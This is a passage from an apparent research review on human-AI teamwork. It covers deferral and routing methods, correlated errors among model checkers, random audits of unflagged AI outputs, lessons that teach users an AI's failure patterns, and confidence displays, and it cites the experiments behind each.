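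| Signal | Unusual input | Changed answer | Confident error on familiar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | If confidence falls on strange input | No | No |
| Disagreement among models | If the models' answers diverge | Only if one model has newer information | If the models do not share the error |
| Distance from training data | If it measures the feature that changed | No | No |
| Learned router | If its rule still holds | No, until retrained | Only for kinds of error in its records |

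The "if" entries depend on the system and the data, so only experiments can settle them.

### Eye images with blur, noise and a new camera

*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two learned deferral methods with five methods based on uncertainty. The study used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that can cause blindness. All seven methods used the same type of image network.

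One learned method trained the classifier and the option to defer together. The other first trained several classifiers, then a small network that used their outputs to choose whether to answer or defer. Neither used records of doctors' answers, so the study tests whether a system can pick out its own errors, but not whether a doctor would correct them.

The simplest uncertainty method used a single network's confidence. The other four produced ten answers for each image and treated a wide spread as a warning. An ensemble used ten separately trained networks. Monte Carlo dropout ran one network ten times with random parts switched off. The last two methods drew ten sets of network weights at random. A Bayesian neural network learns the range to draw from during training, and SWAG estimates it from the weights the network had at different points in training.

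The researchers scored each method by the balanced accuracy on the images it kept. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on healthy eyes and the accuracy on eyes with glaucoma. If a method hands over the right images, this score should rise as it hands over more.

On ordinary test images, both learned methods improved the score at first and then made it worse, one after handing over about 15% of the images and the other after about 40%. The two-stage router had learned a shortcut of handing over mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not the classifier was getting them right. This can lower the score. Suppose a classifier detects 44 of 100 glaucoma cases, and the router hands 40 of those 44 to a doctor because they look like glaucoma. The classifier then detects only four of the 60 cases that remain.

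Single-network confidence, SWAG and the Bayesian network all improved as they referred more images to the doctor. Monte Carlo dropout got steadily worse, so measuring uncertainty does not always produce a useful warning. Even the better methods were hard to set up because most of their uncertainty values were close to zero, so a tiny change in the cut-off could send every image to the doctor.

Wundram and Baumgartner then added five levels each of blur and random noise to the test images. Blur made little difference to most methods. With noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network continued to work as intended. The two-stage router's score fell at every rate of deferral, which means it was deferring images the classifier got right and keeping those it got wrong. With the one-stage method, a setting that should have increased deferral sometimes reduced it.

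These results favour uncertainty over learned deferral when images are degraded, but they come from one dataset and two learned methods. The blur and noise were also artificial. The researchers considered adding realistic flaws, but the training images already contained most naturally occurring flaws.

A more realistic test used photographs from a camera not used in the training data. No model classified them acceptably. The AUROC for detecting glaucoma ranged from 0.41 to 0.61, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 on the original images. The two-stage system detected none of the glaucoma cases. SWAG, the best method on degraded images, detected 71% of them but labeled 79% of healthy eyes as diseased.

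Wundram and Baumgartner did not test deferral on these images because they considered it meaningless when the classifiers performed this poorly. A clinic with a new camera would still want to know whether any of the signals would have warned its staff. The system should have deferred almost every image, but a score based on the images it keeps cannot reward that.

### A distance check on new rivers

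In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested a system designed to hand every case to an expert when the inputs are too strange. Its classifier used weather and flow readings to predict whether the Columbia River at The Dalles would be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. They trained it on data from before 2011, and it was right on 92.7% of days from 2015 onwards. They assigned illustrative costs of 100 units to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert review.

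The distance check measures the Mahalanobis distance between a day's readings and the training average, which allows for how much each reading normally varies and how the readings vary together. Yu and colleagues set the cut-off at the distance that 5% of training days exceeded. When a day exceeds the cut-off, the system sets the chance that its answer is wrong to at least 50%, regardless of the classifier's confidence. Accepting the answer then has an expected cost of at least 1.5 units, half the cost of a false alarm. A perfect review costs 1 unit, so the system sends the day to a reviewer.

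The researchers applied the system to ten other river stations without retraining it. The classifier was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, depending on the station, but a rule based on its confidence sent only 8% to 36% of days for review. The distance check flagged every day at all ten stations. The resulting policy had the lowest cost at eight of them, assuming reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time. Two learned deferral rules sent 68% to 81% of days for review, and one of them had the lowest cost at the other two stations. Learned rules can therefore react to unusual inputs, although on the original river both cost more than twice as much as the confidence rule.

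If a check flags every day at a new site, that is a good reason to stop using the model there, but it doesn't help in choosing which days to review. When Yu and colleagues fixed the share of days that reviewers would see, the system's advantage over the confidence rule almost disappeared. When someone who was right 95% of the time reviewed half the days, the system cost 1.77 units a day and the confidence rule 1.78, compared with 1.87 without review. They conclude that a site needs local calibration before long-term use if every day there needs review.

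Yu and colleagues state that the check misses changed answers when the inputs look ordinary, as with the lower temperature limit. It also misses input changes that the distance does not register. A summer might, for instance, bring many more borderline days than usual, each within the normal range. A stricter cut-off catches smaller changes but raises more false alarms. Across the cut-offs they tried, the check flagged between 1.2% and 16.6% of test days on the original river.

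Distance is also an unreliable guide to errors on language tasks. Gorbett and colleagues took claims that two models had both classified as true and tested whether unusual activity inside the models identified the false ones. The AUROC was 0.87 to 0.89 on simple factual statements, but only 0.50 to 0.53, about chance, on a set of natural yes-or-no questions.

### A second model as the warning signal

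Catching confident errors on familiar input requires a signal that does not depend on the model's own confidence. Asking the same model again is easy but can repeat the error. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 students each put graduate-level science questions to OpenAI models from 2025, collecting 50 answers per question. The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the results, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, it was confidently wrong in every student's run, even though the students worded their prompts differently. A smaller version repeated itself less often and was slightly more accurate. Newer models would get more of these questions right, but the study shows that a confident error can persist when the question is repeated or reworded.

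Using several different models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli summarised the overlap in errors as an effective number of independent votes,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · r),

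where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and their shared answer was wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Disagreement was still informative, because the majority was wrong on 37% of the other 681 items. A team that reviewed every item with any disagreement would have seen about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but it would have had to review two thirds of the items. Some of the remaining 29 may be matters of interpretation, since people also disagreed about many of the items.

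Models can all be wrong without agreeing. In Kohli's test, all nine models were wrong on 51 items, but on about 22 of these they were split between two wrong answers, so checking for disagreement would still have flagged them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a test of 67 recent models on 330 mathematics problems, in which every model failed on 17 problems (5.2%). No vote or router that chooses among the models' answers can be right on such problems, but a person may still get a warning if the wrong answers differ. Faulty answer keys would also make every model appear to fail, so the true figure may be lower.

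Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of models are not enough to determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter. Two patterns of errors across four equal groups of questions fit these figures. In the first, all three models are right on one group and a different pair is wrong on each of the other three, so the models never all fail together. In the second, all three are wrong on one group and a different model is wrong alone on each of the others, so they all fail together on a quarter of the questions. For the 67 models, an estimate based on pairwise correlations was that all would fail together on 2.3% of the problems, less than half the observed rate.

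Choosing a checker from another company seems an obvious remedy, but the gain is small. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. For one type of probe, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. Yet the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it did not fall at all. The formula for the overlap explains why. If two checkers each wrongly accept a share p of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

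p² + ρ · p(1 − p).

If each checker errs 20% of the time, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate at which both err from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each checker's error rate to 10% at the original correlation lowers it to 4.2%. The more accurate checker is usually the better choice, unless its errors are also much more similar to the other checker's. That exception is a concern because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found, as Kim and colleagues did, that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

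Shared errors also distort a model's estimate of another model's accuracy. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade answers from other models. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked shared errors as correct, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A team that uses a second model to count the errors its warnings miss may therefore get a count that is far too low or too high.

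People's errors overlap less than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people provided the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. That comparison somewhat favours people, because the same group of annotators determined the right answers.

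A developer could instead train a detector to find errors that two models share. Gorbett and colleagues tried this, using the models' internal activity to rank claims that both had accepted. Their detector reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the kind of data used to train it, but only about 0.65 on new datasets. It did worse than chance in 67 of 428 tests on new datasets. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, 40% of the claims it ranked in the most suspicious tenth were false, compared with 36% of claims picked at random.

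A simpler score needed no labeled examples of shared errors. It measured how close the less certain of the two probes was to changing its verdict, and it beat chance in every test, with an average AUROC of 0.71 or 0.77 depending on the type of probe. When it selected 10% of the claims for review, 23% of those were false, compared with 10% of claims picked at random. Its AUROC was higher than the trained detector's on unseen datasets, but the comparison favored it because the researchers had trained its probes on the same kind of data as the claims it ranked. The score also relies on uncertainty, so it cannot find errors about which both models are certain. On some deception tasks, confidence is no better than chance.

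### Reviewers whose reliability changes

A router can also fail because the person has changed, and even a modest decline in the reviewer's accuracy can make review harmful. In the river study by Yu and colleagues, reviewers had to be right on about 93% of the cases they received to raise overall accuracy, because a missed warm day counted as such a serious error that the system sent them many days the model had right. A simulated reviewer who was right 95% of the time raised overall accuracy from 92.7% to 93.6%, but one who was right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%.

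Declines of that size happen within a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues built a router that considers the time and whether the reviewer's recent answers were right. They tested it on everyday images, with simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators over a session. It raised the team's accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points compared with a router that ignored time. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, but with only 200 answers per annotator, the smallest gain could have been due to chance. The method also helped on chest X-rays, but there they had exaggerated the simulated reviewer's decline to make the differences between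 methods easier to see.

Most of the improvement came from learning a pattern of tiredness that was the same in training and testing. Withholding all feedback about the reviewer's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.4 points. Feedback helped more when accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but still added no more than about 0.6 points. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a router can follow a known daily rhythm, but weaker evidence that it can adapt to a reviewer who changes in a new way.

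Feedback also has a blind spot, because the router learns about the reviewer only from the cases it hands over. If it stops handing over cases when the reviewer is tired, it cannot detect that the reviewer has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally handing over some cases just to gather information. Similarly, a team that reviews only flagged cases learns nothing about the AI's errors in the rest.

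### What random audits add

A random audit reviews a random sample of the items that received no warning. Choosing items this way does not require knowing why the system might fail, so the audit can reveal all three kinds of novel failure, including changes in the correct answer that no signal computed from the input can detect.

Even when an audit finds no errors, many may remain. Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly chosen unflagged items and all are right. If 1% of the unflagged items were wrong, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 1%, so 100,000 unflagged items could still contain about 1,000 errors. Chen uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard two-sided method, which would put the limit at 1.2%.

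When an audit of n items finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 items with no errors. If the audit of 300 items finds one error, the bound rises from about 1% to about 1.6%.

In practice a team has to divide its time between random items and flagged ones. Suppose an AI has produced 100,000 answers and reviewers have time for 1,500. They check the 1,200 with the strongest warnings and 300 drawn at random from the other 98,800:

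| | Items reviewed | Errors found | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest warnings | 1,200 | 360 | 30% |
| Random unflagged items | 300 | 6 | 2% |

Six errors in the random sample of 300 suggest that about 2% of the 98,800 unflagged answers, or nearly 2,000, are wrong. The warnings would then have caught only about 15% of all the errors, although they look excellent when judged by errors corrected. The estimate is rough, because the sample is compatible with anything from about 730 to 4,250 missed errors, but even the low end is twice the number that the warnings caught.

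The 30% error rate among flagged items can't be used to estimate errors in the other answers, because the team chose the flagged items for being likely to be wrong. Reviewing more flagged items would not change that. In the random sample, every unflagged answer has the same chance of selection, 300 in 98,800, so each error found represents about 329 errors among all the unflagged answers. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated draws would equal the true number of errors. A team can check some groups of items more heavily than others, as long as every item has a known chance of selection and the team weights the errors it finds accordingly.

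The audit takes up review time that could be used to correct more errors. If the next 300 answers in order of warning strength had an error rate of 20%, reviewing those instead would have corrected about 60 errors rather than six. The best split between random and warning-based review depends on how much the team already knows about the warnings. A larger random share makes sense when the system is new, when it moves to a new site or when the right answers may have changed. Halving the typical error of the audit's estimate takes four times as many random items.

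Repeated audits can also detect changes, including ones that might not affect confidence or distance at all. If 2% of unflagged items are normally wrong, a monthly audit of 300 of them finds six errors on average. If the right answers then change and the error rate rises to 6%, the average becomes 18. A team that investigates whenever it finds 12 or more errors would have a false alarm in about 2% of normal months and about a 95% chance of catching the change in its first month.

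Rare errors are much harder to find. If a kind of error affects one answer in 10,000, a random audit of 300 answers has only a 3% chance of including one. Random checking would require tens of thousands of reviews to be likely to find such an error, so one that could cause great harm needs a targeted search or another safeguard.

An audit also counts only the errors that auditors recognise. If they recognise half of them, a measured error rate of 2% means a true rate of about 4%. In the datasets of Berger and colleagues, people who had not seen the AI's answer disagreed with it in only 47% of the cases they received in which it was wrong. If auditors did no better, finding no errors in 300 items would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 2.1% instead of 1%. If auditors share the misconception that caused an error, they will miss that error however many items they read.

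Auditors can also mark correct answers as errors, which matters especially when true errors are scarce. If they cleared correct answers as often as the early-morning radiologists cleared healthy mammograms, they would report about 50 errors in 300 flawless items. By late morning they would report about 85, and the AI would seem to be getting worse. A second reviewer can settle disputed items, and where the facts emerge later, as with a measured river temperature, the team can check the answers against them. The team can also mix in items with known errors to measure how many the auditors catch, although it can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about.

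## Experiments in teaching people where an AI fails

Through tests and audits, a team collects examples of the AI's errors. If the errors cluster in recognisable types of case, the team can describe those types to users before they start work. Such a description, for example "word problems with fractions", is a *failure pattern*. Unlike a warning attached to a single answer, a failure pattern helps only if users remember it and recognise the cases it covers.

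To teach users where an AI system fails, developers first run it on cases with known answers and collect its errors. They then look for groups of similar cases in which errors are common and describe each group in words, often with the help of a language model. Finally, they teach users these descriptions, usually with practice cases and feedback. Users don't learn about failures that are missing from the collected data.

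In an early version, users studied examples and wrote their own descriptions of the groups. Only half of the users described the groups accurately, and those who did performed significantly better. Because of that result, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) automated both finding the groups and describing them.

### How the automated method works

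For each past case, their algorithm, IntegrAI, needs the right answer, the AI's answer, a person's unaided answer, and a record of whether a person working with the AI relied on it. This record shows people's habits before any teaching. If people already ignore the AI's bad answers in a group of cases, a lesson about that group would change nothing.

An embedding model first turns each case into a list of numbers, so that cases with similar content get similar lists. A group consists of all the cases near some central point. A case with embedding e and AI answer a belongs to the group if

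‖w ∘ ((e, a) − c)‖ < γ,

where c is the centre, γ is the radius, and w gives some features more weight than others. Each group carries one recommendation, to use the AI's answer or to ignore it. The algorithm searches for the centre, radius, weights and recommendation with the largest gain,

G = Σ [loss under the person's present habit − loss under the recommendation],

summed over the cases in the group. It can also require a minimum gain, a minimum and maximum group size, and a minimum share of cases for which the recommendation is right. After finding one group it searches for the next, counting only the improvement beyond the groups it already has.

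A language model receives 15 cases from inside a group and five from outside it, and writes a short summary of the group. The algorithm then finds the outside case that fits the summary best and the inside case that fits it worst, adds both to the examples, and has the model write a new summary. For a group of pictures of empty highways at night, the first summary mentioned the road, the darkness and the weather but not the lack of traffic, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. Adding a picture of a busy street, taken from outside the group, led the model to add that the highway was uncongested.

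Training starts with a few practice cases and a card showing the accuracy of people, of the AI overall, and of the AI on various subgroups. Each lesson then presents one case from a group. The user answers it after seeing the AI's output, then learns whether each of them was right. The lesson then shows the description, the recommendation, human and AI accuracy in the group, and a gallery of similar cases. Users repeat the lessons they got wrong.

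### A gain on street images and none on exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred street photographs with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

| Share of right answers | Street images | Exam questions |
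|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

On the street images, the lessons raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points, and the taught users scored higher than either the AI or people alone. It is less clear that the descriptions caused the gain. Another group of users practised on cases selected by a different algorithm and got feedback but no descriptions. Their accuracy was 80.4%, and chance could easily produce the 2.2-point gap between the two groups, which had about 50 people each. The descriptions were also vague. One described a set of images as "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions", which would fit much of the collection. Taught users chose the AI's answer more often, in 25.5% of cases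 instead of 16.5%, so practice and greater reliance on the AI may explain part of the improvement.

The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. The model tested, GPT-3.5, was far weaker than those people use now, but the possible reasons for the result still apply. Mozannar and colleagues point to the 20-point gap between GPT-3.5 and the participants, and to the model's written explanations, which often expressed uncertainty and so already warned users.

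Another reason is that everyone saw the introductory card, including the people who received no lessons. The card showed, for instance, that GPT-3.5 was right on 86% of psychology and sociology questions but only 43% of machine-learning questions. Many of the lessons covered the same subjects. The experiment therefore compared a long lesson with a short one, and gives little evidence of what users would have done with no information about the model's weaknesses.

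### Short descriptions of AI behaviour

A lesson may fail because the developers found the wrong patterns or because users could not act on the right ones. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, ruled out the first cause by inventing the AI's mistakes. Each of their 225 participants judged 30 cases in one task, either spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. The mock AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases but on only three of ten cases from two weak groups, such as two similar species of woodpecker.

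Some participants worked alone, and some saw the AI's answers. Others saw the answers and a short statement beside each case from a weak group, such as that the model was 20% accurate on cases of this type. They did not have to learn the statements in advance or work out where they applied, so the experiment tested the statements under easy conditions.

On the bird task, people with descriptions did better than both people working alone and the AI alone. Without descriptions, the AI's answers misled people about the woodpeckers so often that they did worse on those birds than people with no AI, and the descriptions removed that harm. On the satellite images, people working alone were already right about 90% of the time, and neither the AI nor the descriptions measurably changed the overall score.

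On the hotel reviews, people with descriptions beat people working alone but did worse than the AI. They did no better on the weak groups the descriptions covered. Their advantage came from ordinary reviews, where they accepted the AI's mostly correct answers, a benefit the descriptions were not designed to produce. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that linking the AI's errors to a few groups made the rest of its answers seem more reliable.

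The missed errors are surprising because a review has only two possible labels. Someone who reversed the AI's answer whenever a description appeared, and accepted it otherwise, would have got 26 of 30 reviews right (87%), compared with the AI's 22 (73%). Participants had all the information they needed to do this but still scored below 73%. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that a description should be *actionable*, meaning that it should help a person decide when to doubt the AI and what to answer instead.

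### Are there patterns worth teaching?

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, re-examined the four steps to find out why teaching people about a language model's errors had failed. They first checked whether the errors were concentrated enough to teach, since errors spread thinly over many kinds of question would produce too many lessons for anyone to remember.

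They judge a group of cases by two numbers. Let W be the cases the model got wrong, C the cases it got right, and G the cases in the group. Then

coverage = |G ∩ W| / |W|

error ratio = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ C|.

Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall in the group. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. In the worked example with 1,000 items and 130 AI errors, a group of 60 items with 30 errors has a coverage of 23% and an error ratio of 1. A vague group such as "complex problems" might contain 600 items and 100 errors. Its coverage would be 77%, but its error ratio would be 0.2, and a user who avoided the AI on all those items would lose 500 right answers.

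Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if the model was wrong on at least one case in three (an error ratio of at least 0.5). They applied this test to MMLU and to MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by curriculum standard. On the school problems, GPT-3.5 had five qualifying groups, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one, which covered 11.2%, so a user who corrected every error in that group would still leave 88.8% of the model's errors uncorrected.

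Stringham and colleagues conclude that teachable patterns exist, and they note that one lesson is easier to remember than five. The comparison also suggests that the method becomes less useful as models improve, at least with a fixed cut-off. Lowering the cut-off would include more errors but also teach users to distrust more right answers. The analysis excluded one curriculum standard with 0% accuracy as an outlier. If those failures were genuine, that standard would have been the best candidate for a lesson.

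Neither number measures the human's accuracy. In a group with an error ratio of 0.5, a person would have to be right on more than two thirds of the examples to do better than the model. Every mathematics subject that Stringham and colleagues examined in MMLU qualified as a failure pattern for GPT-3.5, including abstract algebra, in which most users would do worse than the model. IntegrAI avoids this problem by using records of human answers, but Mozannar and colleagues had such records for only 400 of the street images and used a statistical model to fill in the rest.

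### Finding the patterns automatically

The curriculum standards and exam subjects supplied known patterns, so Stringham and colleagues could check whether automated methods recovered them. The simplest method, direct prompting, is to give GPT-4o all of a model's errors and ask what they have in common. D5 uses a language model to describe how the wrong cases differ from the right ones. IntegrAI and mapper graphs first look for clusters of similar cases, then describe them.

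Another language model rated how well the descriptions matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect), and its ratings agreed closely with a person's. A description rated 4 was usually detailed enough to teach, while one rated 3 often left out something important and could mislead. The table gives the average score of the best match for each known pattern.

| Model and questions | Known patterns | Direct prompting | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
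|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, school mathematics | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | no result |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Direct prompting did best overall, and IntegrAI scored no higher than 3.25 in any setting, including tests on three Claude models. Stringham and colleagues suggest that inaccurate descriptions may therefore explain why the earlier lessons failed. But direct prompting scored only 3.00 on GPT-4o's single pattern, so even the best method was unreliable for the strongest model. The test was also lenient because it did not penalize methods for reporting false patterns, and because the researchers told D5 and IntegrAI how many patterns to look for, which a developer would not know.

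All these methods sort errors on an existing test. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model write new test questions. The search alternates between exploring new topics and writing questions similar to those already tried, and it uses web searches and computer code to verify the answers. *ProbeLLM* then groups the failures by both subject and how the answer was wrong. The language model that describes each failure pattern is also given similar questions that the tested model got right, so that it can define the pattern's limits.

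For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this search found 11 groups averaging about 14 failures each, while existing tests had yielded two groups averaging 114. Narrower groups allow more exact descriptions but give users more to learn. Across five models, 32% to 51% of the failures fit no group. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives one reason to expect ungrouped failures, which is that small changes in a question's wording, length or format can unpredictably turn a right answer into a wrong one. Huang and colleagues did not test whether people could learn the patterns. Their search also looks specifically for failures, so it does not show how often users would encounter them.

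### Predicting the model's failures

Stringham and colleagues next tested whether users could tell when to use the model, rather than whether taught users answered more questions correctly. Twenty people read 20 multiple-choice questions and said for each whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then went through lessons based on the same descriptions that had failed to raise accuracy in the earlier experiment, and judged the same 20 questions again.

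Eighteen of the 20 improved. The average gain was 0.88 of a standard deviation, conventionally a large effect. The share of correct judgements rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts and from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics.

People got worse on four subjects, with correct judgements falling from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, from 50% to 8% on machine learning, from 50% to 31% on statistics, and from 50% to 40% on anatomy. They had apparently matched these questions to the wrong lessons. One lesson described the model as good at sociology, and people seem to have extended it to moral scenarios. Teaching had thus led them to trust the model in a blind spot that the lessons didn't cover, where GPT-3.5 was right only 44% of the time. On machine learning and statistics, they appear to have distrusted the model on questions it could answer because they applied a warning about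 calculations.

The study's design makes the overall gain hard to interpret. People saw the same questions twice, so some may have improved because they had a second chance to think, and the study had no untaught group for measuring this effect. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language processing and their friends after a pilot with six online workers, only two of whom they trusted to have understood the task. Ordinary users might learn less, although participants without graduate training in computer science gained more than those with it, 20 points compared with 11.

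The scoring raises a further doubt, because most of the average gain could have come from learning when no lesson applied. Five questions matched none of the lessons, and the correct response was to recognise this. Nobody did so before the lessons, when there was nothing to match, but 63% of responses to these questions were correct afterwards. If they made up a quarter of the test and counted equally, they alone would raise the average score by about 16 points. The average gain for all participants was between 11 and 20 points.

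People also have some idea of where models fail before anyone teaches them. *SciPredict* (2026) tested how well models predict the results of scientific experiments, and found that they were more accurate on questions that human experts rated as easier and more feasible. Those ratings predicted accuracy better than the models' own confidence did. Intuition may be less useful in mathematics and programming, where *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that how difficult a problem is for a model differs systematically from how difficult people judge it to be.

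People who experience an AI's errors do not necessarily learn where they occur. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people worked with an AI that drew diagrams and made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. People used the AI less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The experiment does not show how readily people would learn a pattern in the errors.

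### Whether predicting failure is enough

Mozannar and colleagues judged teaching by the accuracy of users' final answers. Stringham and colleagues object that this measure mixes the ability to predict when the model will fail with the ability to answer the question correctly. A user may correctly expect the model to fail and still get the question wrong, or may use the model's answer anyway because they have no better one. Final accuracy would then not show what the user had learned.

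The opposing argument is that recognising an error does not correct it. The largest improvement in prediction was in global facts, where GPT-3.5 had answered 42% of questions correctly in the earlier test. A user who learns not to rely on it there has learned something true, but a user who knows nothing about the topic and guesses among four options will be right only 25% of the time. That user would get 17 fewer answers right over 100 questions, so the team's performance would fall even though the new measure would count the lesson as a success.

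The value of predicting a model's failures depends on what else the user can do. In the exam experiment, people could use only the model's answer or their own, so final accuracy was the appropriate measure. Someone using a chatbot at home or at work can often consult a reliable source or leave the question open, so predicting failure is useful even if they don't know the answer. For example, the model's answer to a question on global facts has a 58% chance of being wrong, so looking up the right answer is worthwhile if the user would rather make that effort than take that risk.

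Prediction is therefore a useful intermediate measure, but it cannot establish complementarity. A more informative experiment would record users' predictions, let them choose among the model, their own answer and an outside source, and measure errors and time spent. Stringham and colleagues leave open how to help users who know they should not use a model but cannot do the task without it.

### When the model changes

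A lesson about where an AI fails applies to one version of the model. Suppose the AI is right on 40% of some group of cases and the user on 70%. A user taught to ignore the AI on those cases gets 30 more right per 100 than one who follows it. If an update raises the AI's accuracy there to 90%, a user who still ignores it gets 20 fewer right per 100 than one who follows it, and may never notice that the AI has improved.

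The school mathematics results show how quickly lessons can become outdated. GPT-3.5 had five qualifying failure patterns and GPT-4o had one, so at least four of the five lessons for GPT-3.5 would not meet the same standard for GPT-4o. A user who kept following them would often reject correct answers. An update can also introduce errors that the old lessons don't cover.

Developers may also remove a failure pattern once they have found it. Huang and colleagues trained two models on failures their search had found. Performance improved on error-prone questions without falling on general tests, and most of the benefit came from the first 150 to 200 examples. Cabrera and colleagues, writing about earlier systems, argued that repairs are often impractical because the necessary data can be expensive and fixing one fault can cause others. They saw descriptions as a stopgap while developers work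 on a fix, and proposed issuing new ones with each update.

Automated discovery makes such updates affordable, since each new test question in the study by Huang and colleagues cost less than ten cents. Users would still have to unlearn the old lessons, and the new ones may be harder to use. Huang and colleagues compared successive GPT and Mistral models and found that failures moved from broad areas into fewer, tighter clusters. Some weaknesses persisted in altered form, while others narrowed to specialised topics such as hyperfine splitting, a small effect in atomic physics. A lesson on that topic would be useless to most people, and a physicist might need many equally narrow ones.

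Descriptions of how answers go wrong may stay accurate longer than descriptions of which topics are difficult. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to label failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. The common types included confident false answers and plausible replies to a question the user had not meant to ask. The researchers then gave 2,000 of the original prompts to newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The newer models failed much less often, but the mix of failure types stayed similar.

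A user could therefore keep the habit of checking whether a reply addresses the intended question, whichever model they use. But that advice applies to nearly every conversation, so in Stringham and colleagues' terms it has high coverage and a low error ratio. The finding is also based on single replies, labelled by one of the models under test. Potts and Sudhof chose a labelling model much stronger than the original chatbots so that it could detect their failures reliably, but it lacks this advantage when it labels its own replies or those of an equally capable model.

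## Experiments with warnings shown at the moment of decision

A team can attach a warning to an individual answer instead of teaching users about an AI's failures in advance. The warning may be a confidence score, a phrase such as "I'm not sure", a highlighted word, an explanation or a link to a source. Developers hope it will make people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Experiments need to measure these two effects separately, because a display that only makes people more trusting can raise their average accuracy without helping them find errors.

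### Confidence scores

The simplest warning is a number beside the AI's answer. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) compared ways of presenting that number. Fifty people with no training in skin cancer judged whether 15 photographs showed harmless moles or melanomas. Three showed melanomas. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. Some saw no score. Others saw the AI's raw confidence, a calibrated percentage, or the calibrated figure as a frequency. For example, out of 100 similar images, the AI would call 72 harmless and be right about 51 of them.

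People who use a score should switch to the AI's answer more often when its confidence is higher. Only the group shown frequencies did so. The calibrated percentage guided people no better than the raw one or no score. However, each group had only about a dozen people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

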